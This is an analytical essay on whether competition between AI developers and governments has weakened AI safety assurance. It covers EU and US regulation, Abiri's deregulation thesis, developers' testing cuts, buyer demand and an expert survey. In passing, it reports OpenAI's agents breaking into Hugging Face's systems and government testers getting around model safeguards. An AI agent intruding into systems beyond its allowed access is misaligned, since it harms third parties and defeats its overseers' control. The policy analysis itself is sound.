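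Still, most of the Act survived. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. The amendment even strengthened enforcement by letting the AI Office enter the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, copy their records and impose repeated penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only bought itself time.

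### The American repeal and the turn in 2026

The United States is a clearer case of a government citing competition when it removed a duty to produce evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the White House as saying that the order's requirements were "onerous" and would threaten American technological leadership.

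The effect on testing is harder to establish. Developers could still share results voluntarily, and several kept working with the government's testing centre. The order had also always been easy to undo, since any president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress's approval.

In 2026 American politics began to move the other way. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

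Two weeks later, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had no deadlines at first, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals. By 31 December, each company must hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for controlling AI and reviews by company boards are due in January.

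None of the three frontier AI bills pending in Congress would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift. They also say the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, American developers face more scrutiny than federal law requires.

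The accord's deadline is easy to check, but a signed contract with an auditor is little evidence of what the auditor may see or whether a bad result would stop a release. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. They also hire the auditors themselves, as bond issuers hire the agencies that rate them. Government testers might be more independent of the companies, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office.

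The shift toward stronger oversight in 2026 happened while rivalry with China continued, so that rivalry doesn't seem to rule out stronger oversight. But the shift isn't good evidence of a race to assurance, because nothing suggests that buyers demanded the change. A more likely cause is public alarm after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

The accord may also have helped by changing the competition. If all six companies hire auditors in the same month, none loses sales to the other five by doing so. The companies still have to worry about developers that did not sign, including those in China.

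### Abiri's thesis of mutually assured deregulation

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation," Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the most direct argument that competition between countries weakens safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The paper's title refers to the result when each country acts on this belief and all of them become less safe.

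The policy makes sense only if a faster country gains a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers considerably, and the lead is worth more to national security than the protection the country gives up. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are false.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Chinese developers did catch up quickly, but benchmarks can make two models look closer than they are. For example, a model that scores 97 per cent on a test makes less than a third as many mistakes as one that scores 90. A lead of a few months could also matter more once AI speeds up its own development.

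The second assumption, that rules are a heavy burden, also looks doubtful. Most research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review that Abiri cites found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. The EU's own estimate of savings, at most €204 million across all European businesses, also supports Abiri, since that amount is unlikely to decide a technology race. However, the estimate covers administrative costs and not sales lost through waiting.

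Abiri goes further and says that investment flows towards regulated markets. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because Canayaz and Wang found that some kinds of AI framework discourage investment.

The third assumption is the hardest to test, because it depends on comparing dangers with advantages that nobody can measure yet. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, to put biological weapons within reach of small groups later, and eventually to lead countries to deploy AI they cannot control. But repealing a rule increases these dangers only if the rule was reducing them. Biden's reporting duty could have warned the government about a dangerous model, but it did not stop anyone from releasing one.

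Abiri's thesis is also in tension with itself, because the title describes a trap while most of the argument describes a mistake that a government could correct alone. If Abiri is right that rules impose little burden and leads don't last, a government gains nothing by deregulating, unlike the companies in the two-developer game, which gain by skipping assurance. If the assumptions Abiri rejects are partly true, however, governments are in a trap and need an agreement to get out.

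The record since 2023 does not show every government loosening its rules.

| | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Postponed high-risk duties (2026) | New bans and inspection powers (2026) |
| US federal government | Revoked Biden's order (2025) | Voluntary accord with six developers (2026) |
| US states | Colorado reconsidered its law on discrimination (2025) | California and New York passed laws on frontier models (2025) |
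| China | Dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules (2023) | Set pass marks for chatbots (2024) and required labels on AI content (2025) |

China does not fit the thesis neatly. Abiri notes that the final 2023 rules were easier on companies than the draft, but they kept security assessments and algorithm filings, and China has added requirements since. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence on Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because officials deliberate in private.

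Abiri relies heavily on statements by politicians and companies, which show how they justified deregulation but may not show why they wanted it. A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to mention China whether or not it fears Chinese competitors. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued against a patchwork of state rules. By November 2026, its leaders were proposing limits on how capable AI may become. The rivalry with China existed both times, so it alone can't explain what the company asked for.

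### What developers have changed

The most direct evidence of competition reducing assurance comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, when they had once had months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and one of its testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automation can speed up known tests but may miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

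The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI would follow a careless rival, but its safeguards would still depend partly on what that rival does.

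In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy also committed Anthropic to publishing regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic therefore promised more assurance activity while reducing its commitment to act on the resulting evidence.

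Staffing is even harder to track. OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the team mostly researched how to control future AI, not assurance of current models, and some of its members moved to other teams. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI had more or fewer people working on testing a year later.

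Some companies have also added testing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, although they were competing for the same customers. Safeguards also seem to have improved, since British government testers now need much longer to get around them.

Counting these cases wouldn't show whether competition has strengthened or weakened assurance overall, because companies announce the tests they add and seldom the ones they drop, while journalists look for cuts. The reports show that some developers have weakened commitments and have named competitors as a reason, but not how common this is or whether total testing has fallen.

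### What buyers ask for

A race to assurance needs buyers who want evidence, but so far few deployers (organisations that use AI systems) hire an independent assessor. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarises research by Partnership on AI into why. Deployers don't know what regulators expect of them, and many don't know what an assessor could do for them. They also worry about exposing confidential systems and know little about the risks of newer systems.

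Only the first of these causes is mainly a matter for governments. Assessors could address the second with better marketing and the third with stricter confidentiality. The fourth is harder to address, because a hospital that doesn't know how a triage tool can fail has no reason to pay somebody to look for the failure.

Pratt also reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. This is a bad sign, because AI systems can change after release, and buyers who mainly wanted to know whether a tool was safe would keep checking it. The low demand for monitoring suggests that buyers may mainly want a document for the file and see no need for further checks once the contract is signed.

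At a workshop in Glasgow, 52 per cent of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. When asked what would increase demand, 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41 per cent chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. Many attendees work in assurance and would benefit from a law that required it. Even so, the answers suggest that people who sell assurance have more faith in legislation than in insurance, one of the main ways a market could reward assurance.

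Estimates of supply are more encouraging. In 2024 the UK government counted 524 UK firms supplying AI assurance, including 84 specialists, and estimated that the sector added about £1 billion to the economy. But one year's estimate can't show whether the market is growing, or whether competition is the cause. Many of the 524 firms are also general consultancies or AI developers, so the count is weak evidence of how often buyers hire independent assessors.

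American companies' choice of models suggests that price often matters more than trusted assurance. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The companies chose these models because they are cheap, are easy to customise and work well.

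The report is only limited evidence against Nguyen's forecast, because the forecast was mainly about health care, finance and government, while these companies use AI for customer service and programming. A company that downloads an open-weight model can also test it on its own computers, so it may care a good deal about evidence and still see no need for a certificate.

### What experts expect, and what a comparison would need

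Because there is little direct evidence, some researchers have asked experts for their judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest score, 3.49.

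On average, the experts put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures in place, the experts put five risks above 10 per cent. Competition was no longer one of them, although they still put every risk above 5 per cent.

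In their survey, Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts judged how bad such a race would be, not whether competition always causes one, so the survey doesn't show that competition has reduced assurance. The percentages are averages of the experts' opinions, and nobody has been able to check them against a record of past catastrophes.

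To know how competition has affected assurance, researchers would need to know what developers would have done without it. Every leading developer has had strong competitors since at least 2023, so there is no case without competition to observe. Comparing the present with 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because models have also become more capable, tests more automated and governments more alarmed. Any of these changes could have affected the amount of assurance even if a single company had built every model.

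Researchers could make smaller comparisons, such as whether a developer tests a model for less time when a competitor has just released one. Suppose a company tests for an average of three weeks after a competitor's release and six weeks otherwise. That would suggest that competition shortens testing, unless the company also tends to release minor updates at those times, which need less testing.

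The White House accord could provide another comparison, between the six companies that signed it and developers that did not. Suppose outside testers get two weeks with a new model in both groups before the accord, and a year later they get six weeks at the six companies and four at the others. The accord would then account for about two of the six companies' four extra weeks, if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But the six companies may have signed because they already planned to test more, in which case two weeks would be an overestimate. Either comparison would require developers to publish how long they and their outside testers had with each model, and few do.
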